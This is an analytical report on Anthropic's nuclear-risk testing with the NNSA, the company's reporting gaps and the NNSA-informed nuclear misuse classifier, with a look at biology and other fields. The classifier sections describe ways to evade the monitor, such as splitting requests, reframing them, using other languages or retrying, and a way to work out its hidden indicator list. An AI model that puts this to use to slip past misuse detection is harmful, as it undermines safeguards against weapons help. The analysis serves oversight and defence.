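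The arrangement also weakens Anthropic's internal checks. For Opus 4.5, one team tested the model for catastrophic risks and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the official in charge of the company's safety policy made the decision. On nuclear risk, the second team would have had almost nothing to examine. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its higher CBRN threshold, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, but the evidence it gave was about biology. It wrote that the NNSA's results inform its safety measures but did not say whether they affected the threshold decision.

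If the NNSA reported something alarming, executives would probably delay a valuable product because of a figure they couldn't check, since ignoring a warning from the country's nuclear weapons agency would be very hard to defend. A reassuring result is the bigger worry, because nobody at the company has much reason to question it. If the testers were bad at getting answers out of Claude, Claude's score would look the same as that of a model that knew very little.

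Anthropic has published figures on biological weapons that have no equivalent for nuclear weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points, or about 2.5 times as high. Every participant's plan still contained a critical failure. The company's threshold for concern was 2.8 times, but the stated margin allows anything from about 2 to 3 times, so the trial could not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 4 even though the 2.5 estimate was below the threshold, and readers can see from the published figures why that was sensible.

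### The nuclear passage disappears

The nuclear paragraph still appeared in the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, but the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the July card for Opus 5 have no section on nuclear risk. Anthropic (2026) discusses chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones, in its results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, released in September and October, on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety work.

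The change followed a rewrite of the company's voluntary safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Its table of capabilities that call for stronger protection covers chemical and biological weapons but doesn't mention nuclear or radiological ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same structure. Two of the table's four rows concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, and one concerns AI that automates research. The term CBRN now appears only in the policy's history of changes.

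The policy's row on automated research might still cover nuclear weapons, because Anthropic lists "weapons development" there among the fields in which very fast progress could be dangerous. But the company says that for now it will test only for the automation of AI research, so this row does not lead to any testing for nuclear risk.

The new policy took effect three days before President Trump ordered agencies, on 27 February, to drop Anthropic's technology. The policy change is therefore enough to explain why later system cards have no nuclear section, and the omission is hardly evidence that the NNSA stopped testing Claude. The April card contains a faint sign that testing continued. Anthropic wrote there that outside groups, including government organisations, had tested Mythos Preview in areas that included CBRN. The NNSA could have been one of them, but the statement would also be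 true if British officials had tested the model for biological risk alone.

Anthropic explains the change in a footnote to the February Risk Report. It decided to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being" because knowledge can speed up their development much more, while nuclear and radiological threats are limited more by access to materials. It added that it was working closely with the Department of Energy to make sure it was modelling nuclear risk adequately.

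This is a good reason when the concern is amateurs and small groups getting nuclear weapons, and it fits Anthropic's criteria in the same report. The company prioritizes threats that are both potentially very damaging and likely, where AI clearly adds to the danger and early warning is hard to get. A nuclear weapon could do enormous damage, but AI is little help to people who lack the nuclear material, and a plant that makes the material is easier to notice than a small biology laboratory.

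The reason is much weaker for radiological devices, because their material is easier to get. Anthropic could have argued more convincingly that a dirty bomb would do too little harm to count as a catastrophe. The footnote also leaves out governments that already have nuclear material and may mainly lack knowledge. Anthropic's higher CBRN threshold used to cover such state programmes, but its replacement covers only chemical and biological weapons.

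### A different document still covers nuclear risk

Anthropic still addresses nuclear risk in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework because SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, requires the largest developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote in its December 2025 announcement that the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The company also uses it to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

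The framework also covers smaller disasters. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as Anthropic quotes it in the Mythos Preview card, includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. A dirty bomb that closed part of a city for months might well cause that much damage without killing many people. On paper, then, the document Anthropic writes for regulators covers radiological risk more firmly than its voluntary policy does, though the company describes that policy as reflecting best practice.

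But Anthropic can describe in a framework how it assesses nuclear risk without publishing what the NNSA found. The voluntary policy has better rules on secrecy. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic remove material from its public Risk Reports for several reasons, including national security restrictions, but the company must disclose that it has removed something and try to explain why. The February report does this in an appendix that contains only a heading and a note that the company withheld the contents for public safety.

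Readers of a fully redacted nuclear chapter would at least know that evidence existed and that someone had assessed it. Anthropic doesn't have to include such a chapter because the policy's table no longer lists nuclear risk, so it has no omission to mark. Restoring nuclear risk to the table and publishing a mostly redacted assessment would be more informative than saying nothing, as Anthropic does now.

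### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can be fairly sure that the tests took place, because the company and the agency have both said so. Outsiders also know roughly when the tests began, but they can name only two of the tested models, both from 2024.

Outsiders know nothing about the results of the NNSA's tests of Claude. The percentages that Axios reported in 2025 measure how well the nuclear classifier sorts conversations, not what Claude knows about weapons. Outsiders also can't tell how much effort the agency put into testing. A year of red-teaming could mean ten weapons designers working full time or two people working a few hours a week. Without knowing which, a reader couldn't interpret a good score even if the NNSA published one.

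People can still study the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, examines how transparent that card is and how far readers can verify it, and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Work like this can show that a company has stopped reporting on a subject, but not what an unpublished test found.

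### Is the secrecy justified?

Under this arrangement, the public has to trust two organisations that would both like a good result. Anthropic has a product to sell. The NNSA wrote and marks the test, and has publicly presented the partnership as a success, so it would be embarrassed to announce later that it had missed something. This matters even if both are honest, because testers who expect a model to be safe may stop asking questions too early.

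The usual defence of withholding results is that publishing them would show malicious people which model contains the most knowledge, which subjects it gets right and which of its safeguards are weak. This is a good argument against publishing results by topic, or anything about a weakness that still exists.

The risk of helping an attacker doesn't justify withholding everything. A would-be attacker can already learn from Anthropic's biology figures that Claude is considerably more useful than a search engine, and the company evidently decided that informing the public justified that risk. An overall nuclear result would reveal no more about how to build a weapon. Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy, the need to protect nuclear information, explains why the NNSA tells the company so little, but not why Anthropic withholds the high-level metrics it does receive. Officials must already have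 judged those metrics safe for uncleared people to read. The agency may have attached conditions to them, but the company hasn't said so.

A developer can also report a weakness after fixing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a serious example from the company's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Disclosing this in April, while the filters were still off, would have been reckless, but the August disclosure was useful because it let outsiders learn how long the gap had lasted and ask why nobody had noticed.

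Delaying publication works less well when the problem is the model's own knowledge. Anthropic can retire a Claude model or improve its filter before publishing. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so announcing that one gave accurate help with nuclear weapons would direct people seeking that help to it for as long as copies existed. In that case the NNSA has good reason to keep even an overall result secret.

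Independent reviewers could provide some accountability even when the evidence isn't published. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR additional unpublished material, and METR published its own assessment. Readers still can't see that material, but they can read the opinion of an outside organisation that has seen it.

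Anthropic wants to make reviews like this a regular practice, but its current rules would not help with nuclear testing. Reviewers receive everything except what the law forbids the company to share, which includes Restricted Data, and Anthropic probably doesn't hold the NNSA's evidence anyway. A nuclear review would need people with clearances who had no part in the tests, perhaps from an uninvolved weapons laboratory. They could read the transcripts and publish a single page on whether the testing was competent and the company's response adequate. The congressional committees that oversee the NNSA could also ask for the full results in a closed session.

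Much of what the public lacks isn't a weapons secret at all. Anthropic and the NNSA would need to report the same facts about every model, because if they reported on most models and went quiet about one, people would draw conclusions from the silence. They could publish these without revealing a question, an answer or a weakness that still exists:

- which models the NNSA has tested, on what dates, and whether it finished before their release
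- whether the testers had a version without refusals, and whether it had search or other tools
- how many people took part, for how many hours, and how many of them were weapons specialists
- whether the test covered individuals, organised groups or governments, and what the testers compared the model with
- whether the two sides set a threshold for action before testing began, and who decides whether a model has crossed it
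- whether a result has led Anthropic to change a model or a safeguard, once the change is in place
- whether anyone outside the testing team has reviewed the work

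## Building and checking the nuclear classifier

The risk indicators are the only result of the NNSA's testing that has visibly led to a safeguard. They describe which conversations are worrying, so Anthropic can use them without knowing which of Claude's answers were right.

Anthropic published its method in August 2025. After the NNSA's year of red-teaming, the company built a classifier from the list of indicators, created several hundred synthetic test conversations, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked the labels, Anthropic revised the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. The published scores are impressive, but the test was small and could not show whether the list had gaps.

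### From a list to a classifier

The indicators have to separate people who may be developing a nuclear weapon from the far larger number discussing nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Single words are of little use because an arms control student, a power station engineer and a would-be bomb-maker might all ask about plutonium. Better signs would be technical detail that only the bomb-maker needs, or a combination of subjects that rarely comes up in civilian work. It is a guess that the list includes such signs, since neither side has published any of it.

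An outsider could write a similar list, but only the NNSA knows where Claude gave its testers useful help. The agency can also add the dull-sounding subjects that have delayed weapons programmes. Readers can't tell why a subject is on the list, so the list is much safer to share than the findings behind it.

Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to have it, but doesn't name the level. The list is most likely controlled unclassified information, because ordinary engineers seem to have worked with it and the agency evidently doesn't want the public to read it. If it is, Anthropic probably can't share it with another company without the NNSA's permission.

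Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen. They haven't explained how, but the company had published a suitable technique six months earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researchers' summary. A developer writes a set of rules, called a constitution, describing permitted and restricted content, then uses it to generate synthetic conversations for training the classifier. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate more conversations. If the nuclear classifier works this way, the NNSA's indicators would serve as the rules, and the classifier could learn to recognise weapons conversations without being trained on real ones.

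*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier whose constitution, or set of written rules, covers this whole subject in one line, "Designing nuclear or radiological weapons". So a developer can build a basic nuclear filter without government help. Such a filter should recognise someone who asks openly how to build a bomb, but it has much less information to work with when someone asks for help with one innocent-looking part of the work. The NNSA's list should be most useful for requests of this second kind.

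### Testing without real conversations

The ideal test would have used real conversations. The NNSA had a year of transcripts in which its staff tried to get dangerous help from Claude, and Anthropic had its customers' conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Testing on both sets would have shown how well the classifier detects skilled attackers and how often it flags ordinary users.

Neither the agency nor Anthropic could freely share its data with the other. The agency had to treat the transcripts as secret, at least until a reviewer had cleared them. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, and few customers, especially those in other countries, would expect the company to pass their chats to a nuclear weapons agency. Anthropic says that working within these limits was harder than the technical work.

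They used synthetic prompts instead. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, each with an expected label of harmful or benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in all. The NNSA then checked that the classifier's scores matched the labels.

The NNSA can discuss the labels on prompts much more freely than Claude's answers. A request for help with a weapon is harmful whether or not Claude's answer is accurate, so an expert who agrees with the label confirms nothing about the physics. Disagreement reveals slightly more, because if the NNSA objected to a benign label, Anthropic would learn that the subject mattered more than it seemed. The agency presumably avoided examples where an objection would reveal too much, so the test may have left out some of the most instructive ones.

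The classifier could also be tested on the real transcripts without either organisation showing the other any conversations. The NNSA could run a copy inside its secure facility, as it did with Claude, and tell Anthropic only what percentage of the dangerous conversations the classifier caught. Anthropic could count the flags on its own customers' traffic and send the NNSA only the totals. They may have done this, but they haven't said so.

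### Working out the numbers

In the synthetic test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a harmful prompt that it missed. Axios first reported that the errors were benign conversations mislabelled as harmful, and later corrected its story.

Anthropic hasn't published how many harmful and benign prompts it used, but the percentages allow an estimate. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. A set of 230 harmful prompts, of which the classifier caught 218, and 86 benign prompts would fit. These counts are inferred, and several similar splits fit equally well, but any set of more than 300 prompts that matches the percentages must include at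 least 12 misses.

With about 230 harmful prompts, the measured detection rate could be off by a few points by chance. The classifier's true rate on prompts like these is probably between 91% and 97%.

The 96% overall accuracy that Anthropic reported in its headline announcement is less useful because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that labeled every prompt harmful would have scored about 73% on this set. If one conversation in 10,000 in real traffic were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

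The lack of false positives (benign prompts that the classifier wrongly flags) is also limited evidence, because the test included only 86 benign prompts. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.5%. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of benign prompts in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 86 of them. When a test produces no errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

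A rate of 3.5% would be a serious problem because real threats are so rare. Suppose that people have a million nuclear-related conversations with Claude, and that 100 of them are concerning. Both numbers are made up, but the result would be similar for any threat this rare. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100, and its false flags would depend on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False flags | Concerning conversations caught | Share of flags that are real |
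|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | About 35,000 | 95 | 1 in 370 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | 1 in 2 |

At two minutes per flag, an analyst would need about 29 weeks of full-time work to read the flags in the first row and about one week for those in the second. The published test can't distinguish between these cases. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.01% would require the classifier to label 30,000 benign prompts without a mistake, far more than NNSA experts could reasonably check by hand.

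Anthropic doesn't need the NNSA's experts to estimate the false-positive rate, though. Almost all real nuclear conversations are benign, so the share that the classifier flags is a good estimate. If it flags one in a thousand, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.1%. The company must have had this figure within days of turning the classifier on, and could publish it without revealing anything about weapons.

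The detection rate is much harder to measure this way. When the classifier misses a harmful conversation, it goes unflagged like the harmless ones, so nobody knows how many it misses. The 94.8% figure therefore comes entirely from the synthetic prompts, and its accuracy in real use depends on whether they resemble what a real attacker would write.

### Real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already using it experimentally to monitor an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If that was 10%, the classifier would have caught only nine or ten of the 100 concerning conversations in the example above. Partial coverage is more likely to catch a persistent user. Someone who had ten separate concerning conversations would have about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the system picks conversations at random.

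Anthropic says the classifier performed well, but that real conversations were more complex and surprising than its synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing those events. The synthetic test had produced no mistakes of this kind, so its benign prompts evidently didn't include enough conversations like these, even though nuclear policy was one of the subjects the indicators were supposed to classify as harmless.

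A second stage of review, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected the mistakes. The system reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were about current events. A question about another country's enrichment programme is hard to judge alone, but much easier when many people are asking similar questions in the same week.

A second stage like this could make even a high false-positive rate manageable. If it dismissed 99% of the 35,000 false flags in the example, analysts would have about 350 left to read. But it will sometimes dismiss real threats too. If it dismissed one in ten of them, the system would catch about 86 of the 100 concerning conversations instead of 95. This risk is probably greatest during a crisis, when an attacker's questions would arrive among thousands from people following the news. Anthropic hasn't published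 error rates for the second stage or, more importantly, for the two stages combined.

Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in real use comes from some of its own red-teamers. They were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers presumably didn't write their prompts from the NNSA's list. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they tried or how many the classifier missed. The red-teamers also weren't trying to get past the classifier, whereas an attacker who had read the announcement would know about it and could try to.

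Anthropic did not report catching a real user who was trying to develop a weapon. There may have been no such user in the conversations it monitored, or it may have had good reason not to disclose one.

### Flagging and blocking

A classifier can block a conversation or report it afterwards. Press accounts of the nuclear classifier often describe blocking. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) says the tool can block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". This also gets the categories wrong, since reactors are the standard example of a benign subject. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) reports that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations while letting educational ones through.

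Anthropic's announcement presents the classifier as part of a system for identifying misuse and doesn't say that it stops Claude from answering. The company could use it to block conversations, since it labels them in real time. If the classifier only flags conversations, Anthropic has to rely on Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, and on any other filters it runs, to prevent dangerous answers. The classifier would then help Anthropic find the person who asked, so that the company can investigate or close the account.

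Late detection is still quite useful for nuclear weapons. Building one takes years, mostly because fissile material is hard to obtain, so a company that notices a suspicious user a week later may still have time to warn someone. Late detection is less useful for radiological devices, which people could assemble much faster, and when the user has hidden their identity or lives somewhere the authorities won't act. In those cases, only blocking would help.

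A classifier's mistakes do more harm when it blocks answers than when it only flags conversations for review. A false flag takes up an analyst's time and may lead a stranger to read an innocent person's conversation, but the user still gets an answer, while a false block can stop a student's coursework. Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that false blocks can be common. When it revised the filters that switch Claude Fable 5 users to a weaker model, the number of switches fell by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

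Blocking and flagging also work differently against people who keep trying. If each new wording of a harmful question has a 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tries 20 wordings has about a two in three chance of getting at least one through. That one success may be all they need if the classifier blocks, but if it flags, an analyst can see the other 19 or so attempts. A sensible system would do both, flagging at a low score and blocking at a high one, and would treat a run of blocked attempts as a reason to investigate. Anthropic hasn't said whether it does this with nuclear conversations.

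### A test written from the same source

Anthropic built the classifier from indicators supplied by the NNSA and generated the test from the agency's example prompts. The NNSA then checked the results. The test therefore mostly measured whether the classifier had learned what the NNSA considers dangerous. This is useful to know, but if the agency overlooked a way in which Claude could help a weapons programme, the omission would affect both the classifier and the test, so the 94.8% score would not reflect it.

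The score may also be too high if it comes from prompts that Anthropic had already used to revise the classifier, because it would partly reflect fixes made for those particular prompts. Developers normally test a classifier on examples they haven't used to train or adjust it. According to Axios, Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. The company also tested and revised the classifier repeatedly, and it doesn't say whether the final score comes from new prompts.

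The classifier may not cover radiological devices. Its indicators concern nuclear weapons development, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention radiological devices, though Salem gives a dirty bomb as an example of what the tool might prevent. Dangerous questions about these devices may be harder to separate from innocent ones, because radioactive sources are routine equipment in medicine and industry. The classifier might also miss people planning attacks on nuclear sites, which worry the Frontier Model Forum, because they might never ask about weapons physics.

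A careful user could also try to evade the classifier by spreading the work over many conversations or accounts so that no single one looked suspicious, presenting it as an industrial project, or asking in another language. Anthropic hasn't said whether its synthetic prompts included any of these methods. The NNSA's red-teamers had probably tried some of them on Claude, which is one more reason to run the classifier on their transcripts inside the secure facility.

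The best check would be a new set of prompts from weapons experts who did not help write the list. They would know how the classifier works and would try to get useful help from Claude without triggering it. Most of their questions could stay inside the facility. Anthropic would learn from the detection rate how well the classifier performs against skilled attackers, and the NNSA could revise the list to cover the attempts that succeeded.

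### Working out the list from what gets flagged

People who can see what a classifier blocks may learn something about the list it was built from. Suppose a question contains 16 technical details, one of which triggers a block. The user could find that detail in four attempts by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. The search would take longer with real classifiers, because they evaluate the whole conversation and two details that are harmless separately may be suspicious together. With enough attempts, though, a user could still work out roughly which details the classifier responds to.

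Silent flagging makes this much harder, because the user sees the same reply whether or not the classifier reacted. The only signal is that Anthropic may eventually close the account, and the user can't tell which question was responsible. Flagging therefore protects the list better than blocking, but gives the public less protection from a dangerous answer.

A user could learn only a limited amount this way. The classifier doesn't contain secret designs, and a flag doesn't show that an answer is correct. The NNSA also wrote the list for people outside the government, and presumably considered what would happen if it leaked. But the list could alert an attacker to a subject they hadn't realised was important, and it would show them which subjects the classifier doesn't cover.

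Sharing the classifier with other companies increases this risk. An attacker who tests Anthropic's copy must use an account that the company can watch and close, but someone with their own copy could privately run millions of questions through it. That is a good reason not to publish the classifier or bundle it with an open-weight model.

### Has anyone else adopted it?

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build similar safeguards in partnership with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. This is technically plausible because the classifier judges text, and a conversation about weapons looks much the same whichever chatbot is used.

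No other company has publicly said that it uses the method. The Frontier Model Forum's page about its AI-Nuclear workstream lists Axios' story about the classifier but names no adopters. In January 2026, five months after the announcement, the Forum said it was still unclear which nuclear safeguards developers should build and use, and linked this uncertainty to heavy regulation and the sensitivity of nuclear information.

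It is also unclear what Anthropic has shared with the Forum, which could be a description of the process, the trained classifier, the synthetic prompts or the NNSA's list of indicators. A description is the easiest to share and the least useful, because the process requires the NNSA's indicators and time from the agency's staff to check the results. A developer that wanted to copy Anthropic would need its own agreement with the NNSA, or at least permission to use the existing list.

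Other developers may have adopted the method without announcing it, since companies don't usually publish the details of how they catch misuse. But they have less reason than Anthropic to use it. Some, like xAI, have argued that the nuclear risk is low, and a developer of open-weight models can't make people run a classifier on their own computers. To get more companies to use one, it would be more practical for the NNSA to give each approved company a copy, under the same conditions as the list, than to host the classifier itself. Hosting would be cheapest, but developers would have to send the agency their users' conversations, which Anthropic avoided doing.

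### Does it still run?

Anthropic said in August 2025 that the classifier was already in use, and it has released many new models since then. It hasn't publicly confirmed that the same classifier was still running in 2026, but there is good evidence that the company still monitors nuclear conversations in some way.

Much of that evidence comes from a job advertisement. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent dangerous uses of its models, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. A copy of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), describes an analyst who reads real conversations and quickly decides whether they are benign research or a credible attempt to cause harm. The analyst also takes over monitoring for this area, handles urgent cases and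 works with engineers to improve the detection models.

This fits a system that flags conversations and passes them to a person. It also explicitly covers radiological harm, which the 2025 announcement did not. But the advertisement doesn't mention the classifier developed with the NNSA, so the detection models could be that classifier, a revised version or something else. Applicants need a degree or experience in a physics-related or nuclear field, and familiarity with NNSA guidelines is preferred. The advertisement lists no security clearance requirement.

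An advertisement for a more technical job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, did seek someone able to work with classified information, who would build classifiers to distinguish civilian nuclear programmes from weapons development. An engineer with the right clearance could read the NNSA's transcripts inside the facility and see for themselves what the classifier misses. They still couldn't put any secrets they learned into software that runs on commercial servers, but they might ask the agency better questions.

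Anthropic also has a legal reason to keep some kind of nuclear safeguard, because its compliance framework under California law covers nuclear threats. If it had quietly turned off its nuclear monitoring, it would have to explain what it was doing instead.

Anthropic's other reports from 2026 are less informative. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of subjects with additional safeguards but, like several of the company's cards since April, has no section on nuclear risk. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven categories include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so it probably hadn't found a serious nuclear one that it was willing to publish.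 Such attempts may be very rare, the classifier may miss them, or the company may have shared them only with the authorities.

Anthropic also has not said how much traffic its nuclear monitoring now covers. Coverage could have risen to 100 percent since 2025, or the system could have gaps that nobody has noticed, like the one The Next Web described in Anthropic's biological and chemical filters.

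Anthropic can run the classifier without the NNSA, so President Trump's February 2026 order to agencies would not have forced the company to turn it off. But Anthropic needs the agency to keep the list of indicators up to date. The only models the NNSA is publicly known to have red-teamed came out in 2024, and current models can work through long technical tasks that those could not. If the agency hasn't revised the indicators since then, the classifier may be designed to detect the kinds of help that a much weaker model could give.

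## Whether biology, chemistry and cybersecurity could follow the same pattern

When Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier, it described its work with the NNSA as a kind of partnership that "can be replicated in other national security domains". The most likely candidates are biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because developers already test their models in those fields and the government holds secrets about all three. But the nuclear work relied on circumstances that neither Anthropic nor the NNSA created, and few of them exist in the other fields.

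### What made the nuclear case workable

Congress made nuclear weapons data secret long before language models existed, so university researchers had never had access to such material and lost nothing when the NNSA kept its test questions secret. The experts who could mark the answers already worked for the government or its contractors, so the agency could staff a test from its own laboratories.

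Hardly anyone outside government needs the dangerous part of nuclear knowledge. Reactor engineers and radiologists use nuclear physics but don't have to design weapons, so a classifier has a reasonable chance of telling them apart from a bomb-maker. Getting the material for a weapon also takes years, which made it tolerable for the NNSA to spend a year on red-teaming and for Anthropic to build a classifier that may only flag conversations afterwards. The NNSA could also write a list of warning signs that was useful to Anthropic without revealing the secrets behind it.

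Legal secrecy and government expertise are reasons to run a test in a classified facility. The number of legitimate users, the physical delay and the shareable list affect whether the test leads to a working safeguard. A field can suit classified testing but lack the conditions for a working safeguard, or the reverse.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
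| Is the dangerous knowledge already secret by law? | Mostly | Rarely, apart from threat intelligence | Rarely, apart from some defence research and threat intelligence | Sometimes. Governments keep some software flaws secret, but private researchers find many others |
| Who has the expertise? | Government laboratories | Universities and companies, with a smaller group in government | Industry and universities, with a few defence laboratories | Private researchers and the intelligence agencies |
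| How many legitimate users need the dangerous part? | Almost none outside government | Many, including vaccine researchers | Some, including people who develop drugs and pesticides | Most of the security profession |
| Does a physical barrier buy time? | Yes, usually years | Some, through laboratory skill and equipment | Some, through ingredients and production | Almost none |
| Can the government release a useful warning list? | Yes, to selected companies | Partly | Yes, and much of it is already public | Only in general terms while the flaws remain unfixed |

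These are rough judgements. A column for radiological devices, which the NNSA covers together with nuclear weapons, would look more like the chemistry column than the nuclear one.

### What the government ordered in 2024

The Biden administration's testing plans differed by field. In its October 2024 national security memorandum, the White House put the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in charge of unclassified testing for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with hacking. For biology and chemistry, the memorandum required only a roadmap for future classified tests within 210 days and an Energy Department pilot project within 270.

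The officials writing the roadmap needed safeguards to ensure that nobody would misconstrue the tests as work on offensive weapons, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). This problem hardly arises with nuclear testing, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and its weapons designers can discuss bombs in secret without breaking a treaty. But it renounced biological weapons in 1969 and has joined treaties that ban both biological and chemical ones. If government experts met in a secret facility to ask an AI model for new ways to spread disease, other countries might suspect them of developing weapons, and the biological treaty has no inspectors who could reassure them. This is a good reason to do as much biological testing as possible in the open.

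The roadmap was due in May 2025 and the pilot project in July, both after President Trump took office. There is no public sign of either. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* had described the department's job as leading on nuclear and radiological risk and coordinating on chemical and biological threats, which suggests the department never expected to repeat the NNSA's role in chemistry and biology.

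Unclassified testing has made more progress. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards for these tests. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), CAISI will test the three companies' models in classified environments. Public accounts of the agreements don't specify which subjects the classified tests cover, so the government may have started classified biological testing without publishing the plan for it.

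### Biology

Biologists publish most of what they know, including much of what an attacker would want to read. Officials have had little success changing this. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The board could only advise. It reversed its recommendation within months, and both papers appeared in 2012. The executive order that governs most classified U.S. information also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security.

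A company can commission a serious biology test from people without clearances and publish the results. Anthropic reported results from nine kinds of biology test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and outside firms and research groups designed many of the tests. The model scored 48% on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts average 22%.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise planned, on paper, how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Those with Claude scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Before the trial, the company decided that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability.

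Outsiders can question these figures because Anthropic published them, but nobody outside the classified facility can do the same for Claude's nuclear knowledge. Participants had four days in this trial and two in the trial of the older Claude Opus 4. The published scores imply that people without Claude averaged about 27% in the two-day trial and 34% in the four-day one. Extra time may help unaided people catch up, so the ratio might have passed 2 if Anthropic had kept the shorter limit. It might also have fallen, since the people using Claude would have had less time too.

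The government's own test is the exception, because Anthropic's card describes it briefly but gives no result. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days red-teaming it. Its testers examined whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and propose new biological threats. CAISI would have been right to withhold any credible new threat the model proposed, but publishing an overall verdict would not have helped an attacker. So a test can be as opaque as the NNSA's even in a field where the law keeps little of the science secret.

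Outsiders have examined Anthropic's tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether the company's evaluations supported its decision to give Opus 4 stronger protections. The *Review of the CB risk determination* covers a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon, but they found several weaknesses in the evidence. They estimated that on one biological design task, Anthropic had given its human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which could make the model look less capable than it is. They also objected that no third party had checked the company's conclusion on chemical and biological risk.

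The government could still contribute, since intelligence agencies may know where hostile programmes have failed and testers could base some questions on that. The memorandum assigned the Department of Homeland Security to supply this kind of threat information. But these questions would probably make up only a short supplement to a biology test, and scientists outside government could write the rest. The government may also be short of people to do the work. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity efforts years after cutting the departments responsible for them.

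The nuclear classifier's method is harder to apply in biology because dangerous and legitimate users resemble each other. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Scientists are the people most likely to have an innocent reason to ask about a pathogen, whereas almost nobody has an innocent reason to design a warhead. A list of warning signs would therefore have to rely more on who is asking and what else they have asked, and would produce more false alarms.

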